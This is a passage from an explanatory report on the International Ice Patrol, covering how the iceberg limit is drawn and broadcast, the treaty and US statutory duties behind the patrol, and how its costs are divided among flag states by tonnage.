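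The Ice Patrol can also keep an iceberg in its database more than 30 days after it was last seen if deleting it seems unwise. According to the Ice Patrol's figures, these icebergs made up less than 1% of database entries in 2024 but 5% of the icebergs that set the limit of where ships could safely go.

### Drawing the iceberg limit

An officer draws the limit around the error circles, not just the predicted positions. The 1994 instructions required a polygon with no more than seven corners that touched the circles of the outermost icebergs and enclosed no more sea than necessary. The corners had to be easy to plot, since many navigators copied them by hand from a radio message.

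The bulletin for 21 July 1994, which Armacost and colleagues reproduce, shows how much margin this gave. The southernmost icebergs were at an estimated 44°50′N. Observers had last seen them on 15 July, so their circles had reached the full 30 miles. The limit ran about 33 miles south of them. The bulletin also gave an estimated position for an iceberg that nobody had seen since 6 July.

The slow deletion rules add to the margin provided by the circle. The 1994 forecasts also added to it, because they projected the icebergs' drift up to the time of the bulletin but not their further melting. The Ice Patrol has also become more cautious about doubtful radar contacts. In 1994 these contacts could not be used to set the limit, and the July bulletin listed three of them separately as lying outside it. Today the Ice Patrol extends the limit around a doubtful contact in a satellite image.

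These precautions mean that the limit encloses a lot of ice-free sea. The polygon cannot bend inwards, so one iceberg far from the others can greatly enlarge it. On 15 November 2020 an isolated iceberg extended the limit south of 50°N and east of 50°W. The next day the iceberg was no longer on the chart, and the limit shrank back.

A wider limit lengthens a ship's detour. Suppose that the direct route is 2,000 nautical miles long and the ship has to pass 100 miles south of its midpoint. On a flat sea the detour adds about 10 miles, or 40 minutes at 15 knots. If the ship has to pass 200 miles south, the detour adds about 40 miles and takes over two and a half hours. Doubling the deviation quadruples the extra distance. A margin of 30 miles therefore adds little time to most ocean crossings, but the outer part of a very wide limit can add a lot. Captains who keep hearing that there was clear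 water inside the limit may also be tempted to cut across it.

If the limit is too tight, a ship that has followed the advice can still meet an iceberg. In 1994 a very large flat-topped iceberg turned up well outside the published limit, which led Armacost and colleagues to conclude that searches were missing some icebergs. The Ice Patrol learns of this kind of error when someone reports the ice, but it is less likely to discover that the limit is too wide, because most ships stay out of the area.

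When someone reports an iceberg outside the limit, the duty officer first alerts a Canadian Coast Guard radio centre at Port aux Basques, Newfoundland, which broadcasts an urgent warning. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency repeats it by satellite. The Ice Patrol then redraws the limit, immediately if the report arrives between noon and midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and otherwise by 14:00 UTC. After a report on 14 March 2024, the Ice Patrol also arranged for a commercial aircraft to check the area, and the crew confirmed the ice.

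### The bulletin and the chart

The regular warning comes out once a day, between 18:30 and 21:30 UTC (late afternoon or early evening in Newfoundland), and gives the iceberg limit predicted for midnight UTC. It has two versions, a text bulletin and a chart. The bulletin lists the latitude and longitude of each corner of the limit, along with the edge of the sea ice. The chart shows the limit as a line and gives an estimated number of icebergs for each square of one degree of latitude by one of longitude. Both state when and how the Ice Patrol or its partners last searched the area, so that a captain can judge how fresh the information is.

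SafetyNET sends the text bulletin to ships by satellite. NAVTEX sends it by radio to ships within a few hundred miles of the coast, and SITOR sends it by radio over longer distances. The chart goes out by radio fax, which reproduces an image on board. The Ice Patrol's website has both, with files that navigators can load into mapping software. In 2025 every regular warning came out on time.

The Ice Patrol and the Canadian Ice Service issue the warning jointly through the North American Ice Service, a partnership that also includes the Danish Meteorological Institute. The Canadian Ice Service issued the daily iceberg analysis until 28 January 2014, when the Ice Patrol took over for the iceberg season (Ocean Navigator, 2014). Captains get the same bulletin and chart whichever service issues them.

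### What a captain does with the warning

A captain crossing the Atlantic plots the limit on the ship's chart and checks whether the planned route crosses it. If it does, the captain usually moves the route outside the limit. A ship travelling at 15 knots takes more than eight days to get from Southampton to New York, so the captain will receive several new limits before reaching the ice and may have to change course again.

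Ships may still meet ice outside the limit. The July 1994 bulletin urged "extreme caution" anywhere near the Grand Banks. It also asked ships to report all the ice they saw and to send the water temperature and weather every six hours while in the region. The temperature reports went to the US Navy centre that supplied sea temperatures for the melting model, so ships helped improve the forecasts they used.

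Some ships have to go inside the limit, for instance to reach St. John's, an offshore oil rig or Greenland. The chart shows where ice is common, but not where each iceberg is. At 47°N a one-degree square measures about 60 by 41 nautical miles, so an iceberg inside it could be hours away or straight ahead. Captains have to rely on radar and lookouts, and slow down in fog or darkness.

The Ice Patrol can make special daily charts for ships working among icebergs, showing whether an area has isolated icebergs, a few or many. In 2024 it made nine for a Portuguese submarine in Baffin Bay and 22 for American, Canadian and Danish vessels on a military exercise. None of the crews had useful experience of working near icebergs. The Ice Patrol received no requests for these charts in 2025.

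## The treaty duty and the state that runs the service

The governments that belong to SOLAS have agreed with one another to maintain an ice patrol. Only the United States has agreed to manage it, and it may stop on 18 months' notice. A captain who receives the daily warning has no contract with the U.S. Coast Guard and pays it nothing. The United States has run the patrol since 1914, at first without a treaty in force, and has suspended it only during the two world wars.

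### The convention of 1914

The convention that the maritime powers signed in London in January 1914 invited the United States to manage the ice patrol, the study of ice conditions, and the destruction of derelicts, which are abandoned ships still afloat. According to Bassett, two vessels were to do all of this, watching the ice in the dangerous months and clearing derelicts from the shipping lanes for the rest of the year.

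E. P. Bertholf, the head of the Revenue Cutter Service, was one of the American delegates. As a young officer, he had helped drive a herd of reindeer across Alaska to a whaling fleet trapped in the ice. Smith, the officer who flew on the Graf Zeppelin, believes this experience helped persuade the conference to set up a permanent patrol. He was a Coast Guard admiral when he wrote this in *The U. S. Coast Guard in the Arctic and Sub Arctic*, so he may give Bertholf's experience a little too much credit.

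The powers agreed to share the cost of finding ice, but their delegates were less willing to control where ships went. Britain gave them three options. The companies could go on choosing the tracks, governments could force lines outside the 1898 agreement to follow those tracks, or governments could take charge of the tracks themselves. The conference chose the first, adding only that companies must publish their routes and any changes. Khan attributes this caution largely to two old principles, the freedom of the seas and a shipmaster's freedom to choose a course. Captains now had to report dangerous ice and derelicts to nearby ships and to the authorities ashore, but they could still decide how to respond to the ice.

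President Wilson ordered the patrol to begin on 7 February 1914. In July, the House of Commons considered a resolution to authorise Britain's share of the cost (Hansard, 1914). Then war broke out in Europe. By the deadline of 31 December, only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden had ratified the convention, along with three dominions that acted with Britain. Even Britain reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the fighting ended, according to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*.

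The US Senate approved the convention that December, on condition that the country could set higher standards, as the Lyttelton Times' *Safety at Sea* (1914) reported. But the treaty record in the UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* lists a US signature but no ratification.

The same record gives 1 July 1915 as the date the convention came into force. Khan agrees that its wording should have bound the five ratifying states to each other, but says nobody seems to have treated it as binding, and counts it as a treaty that never took effect. The question hardly matters for the ice patrol, because the five states' shares covered only 39% of the cost and the country that was to run the patrol was not among them.

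### Why the patrol sailed anyway

The cutters went out in 1915 and 1916 all the same. The United States had accepted Britain's request to start at once on the convention's terms, and its officials still saw the patrol as a job they had taken on for others. In February 1916 the captain of the Seneca received instructions that the maritime nations had "intrusted" the work to the United States, and that he was to do it thoroughly for the sake of the country's reputation, and the Coast Guard's in particular.

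The United States could defend that reputation at fairly low cost, because the Coast Guard already had the cutters and crews. It also wanted the warnings for its own reasons, because its ports were at one end of the route and its citizens were among the passengers. Other governments did much the same with the rest of the convention. Khan notes that Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries adopted extensive rules to apply it, although no treaty in force obliged them to.

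These motives did not keep the patrol going once the United States needed the ships for war. The country entered the First World War in April 1917, the Coast Guard came under the Navy, and no patrol sailed that year or the next. The cutters resumed the patrol in 1919. A binding treaty would probably not have prevented the interruption, since one was in force in 1942 and the patrol stopped then too.

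### From 1929 to the present text

The 1929 version of SOLAS gave the patrol the binding basis it had lacked, and later versions kept it. In the 1948 version, governments also promised to do everything in their power to make ships follow the agreed tracks where these converged. The destruction of derelicts gradually ceased. Smith, writing around 1950, already considered it obsolete because so few wooden ships were left to drift. The ice patrol regulation of the late 1990s, in a copy published by the Nippon Foundation, does not mention it.

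Revising the treaty used to be slow. Governments adopted the 1960 version in June of that year, but it took effect only in May 1965, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*. The 1974 version, which is still in force, introduced a faster procedure called tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object before then. Governments used this procedure to replace all of Chapter V, the part on navigation, in 2002.

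For shipping companies, the main change was that ships now had to use the ice patrol, whereas the older text had bound only governments. The new chapter also treats Canada as a provider of the service alongside the United States. The two countries' ice services were already closely linked. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the Ice Patrol adopted the Canadian Ice Service's system for predicting how icebergs drift and melt in 1998. The payment terms moved to a set of rules at the end of the chapter, with a revised formula.

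The drafters also added aircraft to the text. Under the old text, the patrol was to help vessels in distress within the range of its "patrol ships", although aircraft had done all the searching for the first time in 1949.

### Who owes what under Regulation 6

The present duties are in Regulation 6 of Chapter V and the rules attached to it.

| Party | Obligation | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| All contracting governments | Keep an ice patrol and the study of ice conditions going | None in Regulation 6 |
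| United States | Manage the service, send out the information, publish yearly accounts | 18 months' written notice |
| Canada | None spelled out, though its costs count towards the shared bill | 18 months' written notice |
| Contributing governments | Pay a share of the cost | May reduce or end their contributions |
| Ships in the region during the ice season | Use the service | None |

During the ice season, which the treaty sets as 15 February to 1 July, the patrol must guard the southeastern, southern and southwestern limits of the ice, which face the transatlantic lanes. It must also tell passing ships how far the danger extends, study the ice, and help ships and crews in trouble within its range. For the rest of the year, the treaty requires only as much study and observation as seems advisable. In practice, the Ice Patrol issues warnings for longer than the treaty season.

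Regulation 6 does not define what it means to guard the limits. It sets no number of flights, no maximum interval between searches and no standard of accuracy. On a plain reading, the Ice Patrol could fly none of its own aircraft in 2025 and still meet the treaty's terms by monitoring the ice by satellite.

The ships' duty to use the service is just as loosely defined. Using it presumably means at least receiving the warning and taking it into account, but Regulation 6 does not order a captain to stay outside the iceberg limit. On the high seas, it is up to the flag state to punish a captain who ignores the service.

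The managing government may give the patrol's ships and aircraft other tasks, provided these do not interfere with the patrol or add to its cost. This is sensible, since otherwise the contributing governments would help pay for expensive aircraft to stand idle between ice flights. It is less clear how the condition applies to 2024, when the Coast Guard diverted aircraft to other missions, and Regulation 6 has no provision for appointing someone to decide. One could argue that those missions plainly interfered with the patrol, or that an aircraft the Coast Guard never sent to Newfoundland was not a patrol aircraft.

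If the United States or Canada wants to stop providing the service, it must give 18 months' notice to every contracting government whose ships benefit. The governments must then decide together whether to continue the service. The notice period covers at least one full ice season. Notice given on 1 January 2027 would expire on 1 July 2028 and cover two full seasons. Notice given on 1 September 2027 would cover one full season and expire on 1 March 2029, two weeks into the next.

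That might be enough time if Canada took over, since the Canadian Ice Service already does much of the same work. A country starting from nothing would find it much harder.

The notice period does not protect other states if the managing state keeps the job but does less of it. Nobody had to give notice before the 2025 season, which had no flights.

### American law since 1936

In June 1936, Congress passed a law authorising the president to make agreements with other maritime nations to run the ice patrol and share the expense. The original wording, reproduced in OpenJurist's *46 USC Appendix 738*, also allowed for another country to run the patrol and for the United States to pay a share. This option remains in section 80301 of the U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping*, so if Canada ever took over the patrol, the president would already have the authority to agree to an American contribution.

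Section 80302 requires American officials to keep up the patrol for the entire ice season unless the international agreements provide otherwise. Some of the duties it imposes go beyond Regulation 6. The patrol must warn any vessel it knows to be approaching a dangerous area and recommend a safe route. It must record the names of vessels it finds off the regular or advertised routes across the North Atlantic. It is also still responsible for removing derelicts, although Smith declared that work obsolete decades ago. Because the statute requires the patrol, a president who wanted to end it might need Congress to change the law as well as having to give notice under the treaty.

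Section 80303 deals with speed near ice. Khan reports that the maximum fine is $500, the same as in 1936, when that sum was worth more than $11,000 in today's money. The owner of a modern cargo ship would hardly notice it. The fine applies only to American vessels, because the United States does not claim jurisdiction over foreign ships in international waters.

Congress amended the law in 2014, and the changes took effect in 2017. One amendment, section 80304, limits who may receive the patrol's data. Another directs other countries' payments to the Coast Guard's budget for operations and support. The payments therefore go toward the Coast Guard's general running costs, and the law does not reserve them for finding icebergs.

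### Relying on one country's ships and aircraft

An international agency would have to buy or charter aircraft, hire crews, and find other work for them between August and January. The Coast Guard already has the planes, pilots, mechanics and radio links, and it uses them for other work when there is no ice. Its large fleet also provides substitutes, so when the HC-130J was unavailable in 2010, it sent the HC-144A, a smaller plane with a shorter range. The Coast Guard could not do all this from American territory, though, and its ice flights have operated from bases in Newfoundland or Prince Edward Island since 1946.

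The Ice Patrol could also draw on the expertise of other American agencies. For many years a board chaired by the Coast Guard's commandant directed its programme, and the members included the Navy's hydrographer and the heads of the Weather Bureau, the Bureau of Standards and the fisheries bureau. The patrol did a good deal of research in this period. In 1926 Smith introduced a method of mapping ocean currents that let a cutter's crew work out where the ice was likely to drift. In 1931 the patrol gained a civilian scientific staff and a third cutter, which was used for oceanography so that the other two could spend all their time on ice patrol.

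All the members Smith lists held American posts. The present rules give the other contributing governments some control over the accounts, since they have three months after receiving the cost statement to ask for more detail. But they have no vote on how many flights the patrol makes or which Coast Guard missions take priority over it. One government can decide these things quickly and cheaply, but it will usually put its own emergencies first.

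### The Second World War

The cutters began to leave for other work before the United States entered the war. After Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940, the United States sent Coast Guard ships to Greenland, a Danish territory, to show the warring countries that it considered the island part of the American defence zone. The first arrived in May. Ice Patrol crews already knew Greenland's west coast from their expeditions, and The Day's *International Ice Patrol commemorates WWII Greenland Patrol* reports that they and their cutters formed the core of the wartime Greenland Patrol.

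The Coast Guard had as many as fifty armed vessels there. Smith describes crews hauling a 3-inch gun up a mountainside to protect a mine, measuring the depth of fjords so that troopships could enter them, and building lights and radio beacons along the coast. Some of this work helped people understand icebergs. In autumn 1940 the cutter Northland visited more than 20 glaciers in western Greenland and recorded over 3,000 icebergs on a circuit of Baffin Bay. But this information did not help merchant ships near the Grand Banks, which needed to know where the ice was that day.

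Smith reports that no icebergs reached the North Atlantic shipping area in 1940, and *Gulf Ice Charts 1941* describes the 1941 season as so light that the Ice Patrol did not need a continuous ship patrol. The service then stopped from 1942 to 1945.

In March 1943 the British steamer Svend Foyne struck an iceberg off the southern tip of Greenland. The Coast Guard and others rescued 145 people, according to Marine Link's *This Day in Coast Guard History* (2010). The accident is poor evidence of the harm caused by the patrol's wartime suspension, because it happened far north of the waters the patrol guards in peacetime. The patrol resumed in 1946.

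### The funding lapse of 2026

The Coast Guard is part of the Department of Homeland Security, while the other American armed services come under the Pentagon. It therefore shares a budget bill with the immigration agencies. In February 2026 Senate Democrats blocked that bill because they wanted stricter rules for immigration officers after shootings in Minneapolis (The Maritime Executive, *DHS Funding Lapse Appears Almost Certain*, 2026). The department's funding ran out on 14 February, the day before the treaty's ice season began.

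Military personnel and civilians in essential jobs kept working. The Coast Guard's vice commandant, Thomas Allan, told a House committee that this was the third funding lapse of the fiscal year. By then the service had gone without funding for 85 of the previous 176 days, according to IBTimes UK's *US Coast Guard Struggles Under $300 Million Debt Burden* (2026). In April, Brooke Millard, a retired commander who runs the service's relief charity, described utility shutoffs, suppliers refusing to deliver fuel, disrupted communications and late spare parts (DefenseScoop, 2026).

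The dispute was unrelated to icebergs, and its effect on that spring's patrol is unclear. Uniformed watch officers would have stayed on duty, and European and Canadian satellites did not depend on the American budget. Flights were more at risk because they need fuel and parts. The other contributing governments pay their shares to the US government, so they had no ready way to keep the planes flying.

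The Coast Guard was also receiving more investment than ever. Seapower's *Coast Guard Poised to Meet Great Expectations* (2026) reported that the service was quickly allocating $24.6 billion from a budget law passed the year before. Some of that may eventually give the Ice Patrol more aircraft, but the money did not prevent the fuel refusals and parts delays that Millard described.

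## How the bill is divided among states

Governments have used three rules to divide the Ice Patrol's cost. In 1914 they wrote a fixed percentage for each state into the treaty. From 1956 each contributing government paid according to its ships' share of the contributors' tonnage. Since 2002 each has paid according to its ships' share of all the tonnage in the region, including ships whose governments pay nothing. On the figures for 1992, the 2002 rule would have cut the bills of contributors other than the United States by almost half and left the United States to pay the difference.

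### Fixed percentages

Under the 1914 convention the calculation took one step:

bill = fixed percentage × total cost

Khan reports that Britain had the largest share, 30%. France, Germany and the United States had 15% each, and Austria-Hungary, Canada, Denmark and Russia had 2% each.

Accounts differ on how many states were on the list. Khan counts eleven and others thirteen. Thirteen is the likelier number, because the eight shares above come to 83%, which leaves 17% for Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, whose governments also signed. If the list had only eleven names, three of these six countries would have carried the whole 17% and the other three nothing. With thirteen names, only one of the six escapes. Eleven is the number of governments that made the 1956 agreement, so someone may have mixed up the two lists. (The National Archives also gives the number thirteen,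 but for the countries at the conference, and it counts Canada under Britain.)

With fixed percentages, each government knew its share in advance and nobody had to count ships. But the list was soon out of date, because Austria-Hungary ceased to exist within five years and Germany had to surrender most of its merchant fleet after the war.

Fixed shares also cover the full cost only if every listed state pays. When only five states ratified the convention, their shares covered 39% of the cost, and the percentages did not specify who should pay the other 61%.

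Taxpayers, not shipping companies, paid the contributions. In Britain, Parliament voted the money. The bill for the 1930 season was £12,914 9s. 3d., according to Hansard (1931). The American account for the 1931 season had still not arrived by that December, so the Board of Trade budgeted on an estimate of £14,500. It expected £16,500 for 1932–33.

### Shares of the contributors' tonnage

After the Second World War, Britain proposed a new arrangement, which applied to costs from 1950. Eleven governments replaced it with the *Agreement Regarding Financial Support of the North Atlantic Ice Patrol* (1956). Nine more joined later, according to a 2002 Finnish government bill, *Regeringens proposition till Riksdagen om godkännande av upphävandet av överenskommelsen*, which asked parliament to approve ending the agreement.

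The 1956 formula was:

bill = total cost × (tonnage of the state's ships ÷ tonnage of all contributing governments' ships)

Tonnage here means the gross tonnage that passes through the guarded region during the ice season. Officials recalculated the ratio each year, so a government whose fleet shrank would pay less without having to renegotiate.

The shares in this formula always add up to 100%, however few governments take part. If half the shipping in the region belongs to countries outside the agreement, the members still divide the whole cost among themselves. This protected the United States, which could expect to pay only for its own ships as long as the other members paid their bills. It was less attractive to the other members, who were paying for outsiders' ships as well as their own.

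### Shares of all tonnage

The same rule was still in the SOLAS text in the late 1990s, when the Nippon Foundation's copy based each share on the ships of "all contributing Governments". The replacement is in the amended *Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) Convention*, which a committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted in December 2000. The ratio now depends on "the combined average annual gross tonnage of all ships that passed" through the region:

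bill = average cost × (average tonnage of the state's ships ÷ average tonnage of all ships)

Each average covers the previous three years. The cost also includes what Canada spends, whereas the American statement of costs under the 1956 agreement covered only the American operation. All the contributions still go to the United States government, and the rules do not provide for passing any of the money on to Canada.

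The Finnish Government described the change as a move to charging by actual use. Finland had been paying €10,000 to €15,000 a year, and the government expected that to fall because of the new formula and because fewer ships in the region now flew the Finnish flag.

The new rules are also harder to change. Under the older text, the contributing governments could change the terms if they all agreed, and they had to review the contributions at least every three years, according to another page of the Nippon Foundation's copy. The new rules have no such review. They are an integral part of the treaty's navigation chapter, according to the British government's copy, *SOLAS Chapter V Safety of Navigation* (2002), so changing the formula means amending SOLAS, whose members include many states with no ships near the Grand Banks.

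### Greece's bill for 1992

*Cost Reimbursement for USCG International Ice Patrol Activities* (Armacost, 1995) gives enough figures to compare the two tonnage rules. In 1992 the Ice Patrol cost the U.S. Coast Guard $3,318,800. Greek ships accounted for 10,813,944 tons of traffic, the ships of all 19 contributing governments for 76,871,985 tons, and all ships for 144,754,915 tons.

Under the 1956 rule then in force, Greece's share of the cost was 10,813,944 ÷ 76,871,985, or 14.07%, so it owed $466,871.

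With all ships in the denominator, Greece's share would have been 10,813,944 ÷ 144,754,915, or 7.47%, and its bill about $248,000. This second calculation is only an illustration, because it applies a later denominator to a single year and leaves out the three-year averages and Canada's costs.

| | 1956 rule | All ships in the denominator (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | $466,871 | $248,000 |
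| All 18 contributors except the United States | $2,864,009 | $1,521,000 |
| United States | $454,791 | $1,798,000 |
| Total | $3,318,800 | $3,319,000 |

Every contributor except the United States would have paid 47% less. The American share would have roughly quadrupled, to 54% of the total. About $242,000 of that would have covered American ships, and about $1.56 million would have covered the ships of countries that did not contribute. The rules do not require the operator to cover this remainder, but somebody has to pay for the aircraft, and the formula assigns the cost to nobody else.

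Like the 1914 rule, the all-ships rule sets shares that add up to 100% only if everyone pays. For Greece, it is much the fairer of the two tonnage rules, because Greek ships made up 7.5% of the traffic in 1992 while Greece was paying 14% of the bill.

The three-year averages also make a difference, because the cost varies sharply from year to year. The table below repeats the Greek calculation for three seasons. The second column shows what Greece actually owed, and the other two are illustrations based only on American costs.

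| Season | 1956 rule | All ships, single year | All ships, average of three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $145,000 | $101,000 | $123,000 |
| 1991 | $386,000 | $218,000 | $155,000 |
| 1992 | $467,000 | $248,000 | $185,000 |

Greece's bill more than tripled in two years, although its tonnage rose by only 15%. The Ice Patrol's cost nearly doubled because of heavy ice and long seasons, and the contributors' tonnage fell by 30%, mostly because Liberia withdrew. If Greece's share had been calculated against the tonnage of all ships, not just the contributors', and with three-year averages, its bill would have risen by only half.

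Averaging helps finance ministries budget for these payments, but it delays the operator's reimbursement. In 1992 the three-year average cost was about $2.77 million, over $500,000 less than the Coast Guard had just spent. An expensive season stays in the average for three years, so contributors' payments eventually catch up if costs level off.

Adding Canada's costs raises bills again. Based on the three-year averages for 1990–92, each extra dollar of shared cost would have added nearly 7 cents to Greece's bill.

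### What happens when another state joins

The choice of denominator also changes who gains when a new state contributes. The Bahamas had 9,565,175 tons of traffic in 1992 and paid nothing. If it had joined under the 1956 rule, it would have owed about $367,000, and every other contributor's bill would have fallen. Greece would have saved about $52,000, so it had a reason to press the Bahamas to join.

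With all ships in the denominator, the Bahamas would have owed about $219,000. The whole payment would have reduced the remainder left to the United States. Greece would have saved nothing, because Bahamian ships were already in the denominator. Joining is therefore cheaper for a new contributor, but existing contributors no longer have a financial reason to recruit one.

A new member can also predict its bill more easily under the present rule, because the amount does not depend on who else pays. Under the 1956 rule, the first states to join pay the most and each later arrival lowers the cost of membership, so it can make sense to wait for others. It is hard to know how much this difference matters in practice, since a government that wants to avoid the cost entirely can still stay out.

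### How officials count the tonnage

The figures for ship traffic near the ice come from customs records in American and Canadian ports, not from direct counts. They depend on an assumption about which route each ship took.

The treaty counts voyages on two groups of routes. The first group connects the Atlantic ports of Canada, or the Atlantic and Gulf ports of the United States, with ports in Europe, Asia or Africa that ships reach through the Strait of Gibraltar or north of it. The second runs along the North American coast past Cape Race, at the southeastern tip of Newfoundland. A voyage from New York to Brazil is therefore not counted.

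Armacost explains that in the early 1990s the US Bureau of the Census compiled the figures for the State Department. It counted the traffic at all eligible ports in the two countries and presumed that these ships had used the North Atlantic lanes. Governments could get exceptions for ships that had passed south of the extreme limit of ice, but only by asking for them.

To claim the exception under the 1956 agreement, a state had to write to the United States by 15 October with details of each voyage. These included the ship's name and tonnage, its foreign port, the date, and the northernmost point it had reached between 37°W and 61°W. The present rules keep the exception but contain no instructions for claiming it.

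To stay outside the region, a ship has to pass south of a fixed line through 18 points, rather than the iceberg limit for that day. The line marks the extreme limits of ice of all types and reaches as far south as 37°41′N. In 2024 the iceberg limit never reached further south than about 42°N. A ship that crossed 50°W at 40°N that spring was more than 100 miles clear of the iceberg limit but still counted as having passed through the region.

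Counting such ships makes sense because a captain who reads the warning and goes far south to avoid the ice has benefited from the service. Counting only the ships that stayed close to the ice would exempt those that followed the advice most cautiously. The rule also applies to ships that would have gone that way anyway. A tanker from Houston that takes the shortest path from the Florida Strait to Gibraltar passes a little south of the line, so its flag state can claim an exception. But if the captain steers slightly farther north because of the weather, the voyage counts.

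From 1987 to 1992, exceptions removed on average 4.9 million of the 154.9 million tons recorded each year, or about 3%. The effect was much larger for some countries. Poland had nearly half its recorded tonnage removed in 1991. The figures show no Polish exceptions for 1992, and Poland's share of the bill rose from $84,236 to $224,334. If it had claimed exceptions for the same proportion of its tonnage as in 1991, it would have owed about $121,000.

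Apart from 29,905 tons for Honduras in 1990, every exception in those six years went to a contributing government. A country that pays nothing has no reason to compile lists of voyages. Under the 1956 rule, unclaimed exceptions did not affect contributors' shares, because the calculation left out non-contributors' tonnage. The total now includes all ships, so unclaimed exceptions make it too large and every contributor's share slightly too small. If the non-contributors of 1992 had claimed exceptions at the same rate as the contributors, Greece's illustrative bill of $248,000 would have risen by about $5,000.

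Mistakes in recording a ship's flag can matter more. The figures show 18.8 million tons of Lebanese shipping in 1987, more than for any other country that year, and none in the next five years. Liberia had only 6.6 million tons in 1987 but 24.9 million in 1988. The two countries are almost next to each other in the Census Bureau's list, and their combined tonnage for 1987 is 25.4 million. Clerks very probably entered Liberian ships as Lebanese, which would also explain why Liberia's share of the bill fell from 26% in 1986 to 8% in 1987 and rose to 24% in 1988.

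If that is what happened, Liberia should have owed about $437,000 for 1987 instead of $139,870. Because Lebanon was not a contributor, the other 19 contributing governments would have paid the difference, making their bills about 23% too high. If the denominator had included all ships, the same error would have reduced Liberia's bill without changing anyone else's. Armacost does not comment on the Lebanese figure, but mentions that officials had to correct the 1990 and 1991 bills because of a separate arithmetic error.

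The process was also slow. The Coast Guard reported its costs in the December or January after the season, but the tonnage figures took much longer because they required data from two customs services and a round of letters about exceptions. The figures for 1992 reached the State Department in January 1995. The department then sent each contributor a diplomatic note with the amount due. Most governments put that amount in their next budget, so a government could be paying in 1996 for the 1992 season.

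### Does tonnage measure benefit?

The cost of the Ice Patrol depends mainly on the ice and hardly at all on the number of ships, since warning one more ship costs nothing. Between 1990 and 1991 the cost rose by 96% while benefiting tonnage fell by 2%. Defenders of the tonnage rule therefore have to argue that big fleets benefit more, or at least can better afford to pay, rather than that they cause more expense.

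Tonnage has several advantages as a rough measure of how much each state benefits. A large ship is usually worth more than a small one, and a country whose ships make many passages is more likely to lose one. Customs officers already record tonnage, and a government can check the figure against its own register. Equal shares would be simpler, but in 1992 each of the 19 contributors would have owed about $175,000. Canada, whose share by tonnage was $3,326, would have paid as much as Norway, whose share was $515,676.

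The sums per voyage are also small. In 1992 a single passage by a ship of the Titanic's size added $2,000 to its flag state's bill. If the cost had been divided among all ships, it would have added about $1,060. These figures assume that each passage counts separately, which seems to be the practice, since governments claim exceptions voyage by voyage. An elaborate measure of each ship's benefit might cost more to apply than the error it removed.

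The most serious objection is that the formula assigns tonnage to the wrong countries, because it counts only the flag a ship flies. Many shipowners use open registries, also called flags of convenience, which accept foreign-owned ships for a fee. In 1992 Liberia, Panama, the Bahamas, Cyprus and Malta together had 38% of the benefiting tonnage, far more than their own trade could explain. A ship might have a Greek owner, a Liberian flag, a Filipino crew and a cargo of American grain for Rotterdam, and people in all these places would lose something if it hit an iceberg.

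A country's share can change a great deal with its registered tonnage, even if its interest in the service stays the same. Canadian-registered tonnage fell by 96% between 1988 and 1992, from 1.8 million to 77,000, though the country's sea trade did not shrink that much. Canada's bill fell from $31,783 to $3,326. Japan's tonnage fell by 71% over the same period.

There are two good reasons to bill flag states, though neither shows that they are the main beneficiaries. First, the flag state has legal authority over a ship on the high seas, so it is the natural party to a treaty about ships. It also earns fees from its register and can pass the cost on to the owners. A charge of $2,000 per passage would hardly drive a large ship to another flag. Second, a ship's flag is on its papers, while its real owners may be hidden behind several companies in different countries, and officials would have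 to trace them for thousands of voyages. However, the formula works badly if the big registries refuse to pay.

Gross tonnage also does not reflect what a ship carries. An empty tanker counts as much as a full one, and a bulk carrier full of gravel counts as much as a container ship of the same size full of electronics. Cargo value would better measure the money at risk, but governments would need to collect and agree on the value of every cargo, and shippers might not want to reveal it.

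Each state's share depends on the tonnage of its ships and not on how many people they carry, which is strange for a treaty about the safety of life. The Titanic carried 2,224 people and a modern cargo ship of the same tonnage has a crew of perhaps 25, yet both would add the same amount to a flag state's bill. Tonnage does reflect passengers indirectly, because it measures enclosed space, and cabins and dining rooms give cruise ships high tonnages for their weight. Counting people would also require governments to decide how many tons of cargo ship equal one life, so the diplomats' preference for tonnage is understandable.

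The formula also treats dangerous and safe voyages alike. A ship bound for Montreal in April may have to pass close to the ice, while a ship from New York to Gibraltar may stay well clear of it. Their tonnage counts the same unless the second ship goes far enough south for an exception. The count covers only the treaty's ice season, although the Ice Patrol issues warnings for longer, so a ship that crossed in August 2025 used the service without adding to any state's bill. The 1956 agreement did not limit the costs to the same period as the tonnage, so spending outside the ice season could also enter the bill. Counting only ice-season tonnage probably distorts the shares only a little, since most icebergs arrive between March and June.

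The tonnage count leaves out some beneficiaries. Operators of oil platforms off Newfoundland need to know where the icebergs are, but the platforms do not sail between the listed ports. A fishing boat that leaves St. John's for the Grand Banks and returns does not sail between them either. The Portuguese submarine that received special charts in 2024 added nothing to Portugal's tonnage, because no listed route goes to Baffin Bay.

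Counting a coastal state's own ships misses part of its interest in the patrol. Regulation 6 lists protection of the marine environment among the patrol's purposes. If a foreign tanker struck an iceberg near the Grand Banks, the oil would threaten Canadian fisheries and perhaps beaches. Canada's $3,326 share in 1992 was clearly less than the patrol was worth to it, although Canada also supports the service in other ways, including its own ice flights and satellite images.

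The United States also benefits as a port state. Every voyage counted starts or ends at an American or Canadian port, and the ships carry American imports and exports under dozens of flags. On this view, the United States could reasonably pay for more than its own ships, and the 54% it would have paid in the 1992 illustration might be closer to its real interest than the 14% it owed under the 1956 rule.

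But the present formula does not measure that interest either, because the American remainder depends on how many other governments decide to pay. If Liberia had been contributing in 1992, the remainder in the illustration would have been about $462,000 smaller, even though the same ships would have been calling at American ports.

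## Who pays and who does not

A contributing government that does not pay its bill still gets the ice warnings. The United States asked other governments for $22.7 million for the ice seasons from 1977 to 1990 and had received $17.9 million by early 1995. Liberia and Panama owed nearly three-quarters of the unpaid balance. Dozens of other countries with ships in the same waters had never agreed to pay anything.

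### From cost statement to payment

In the early 1990s, the U.S. Coast Guard added up the patrol's cost, the Census Bureau split it among states by tonnage, and the State Department sent out the bills. The State Department still does the billing, according to the Coast Guard.

By then, tonnage figures were taking longer to arrive. The State Department received the 1987 figures in March 1989, about 20 months after the ice season ended. The 1991 figures took 33 months.

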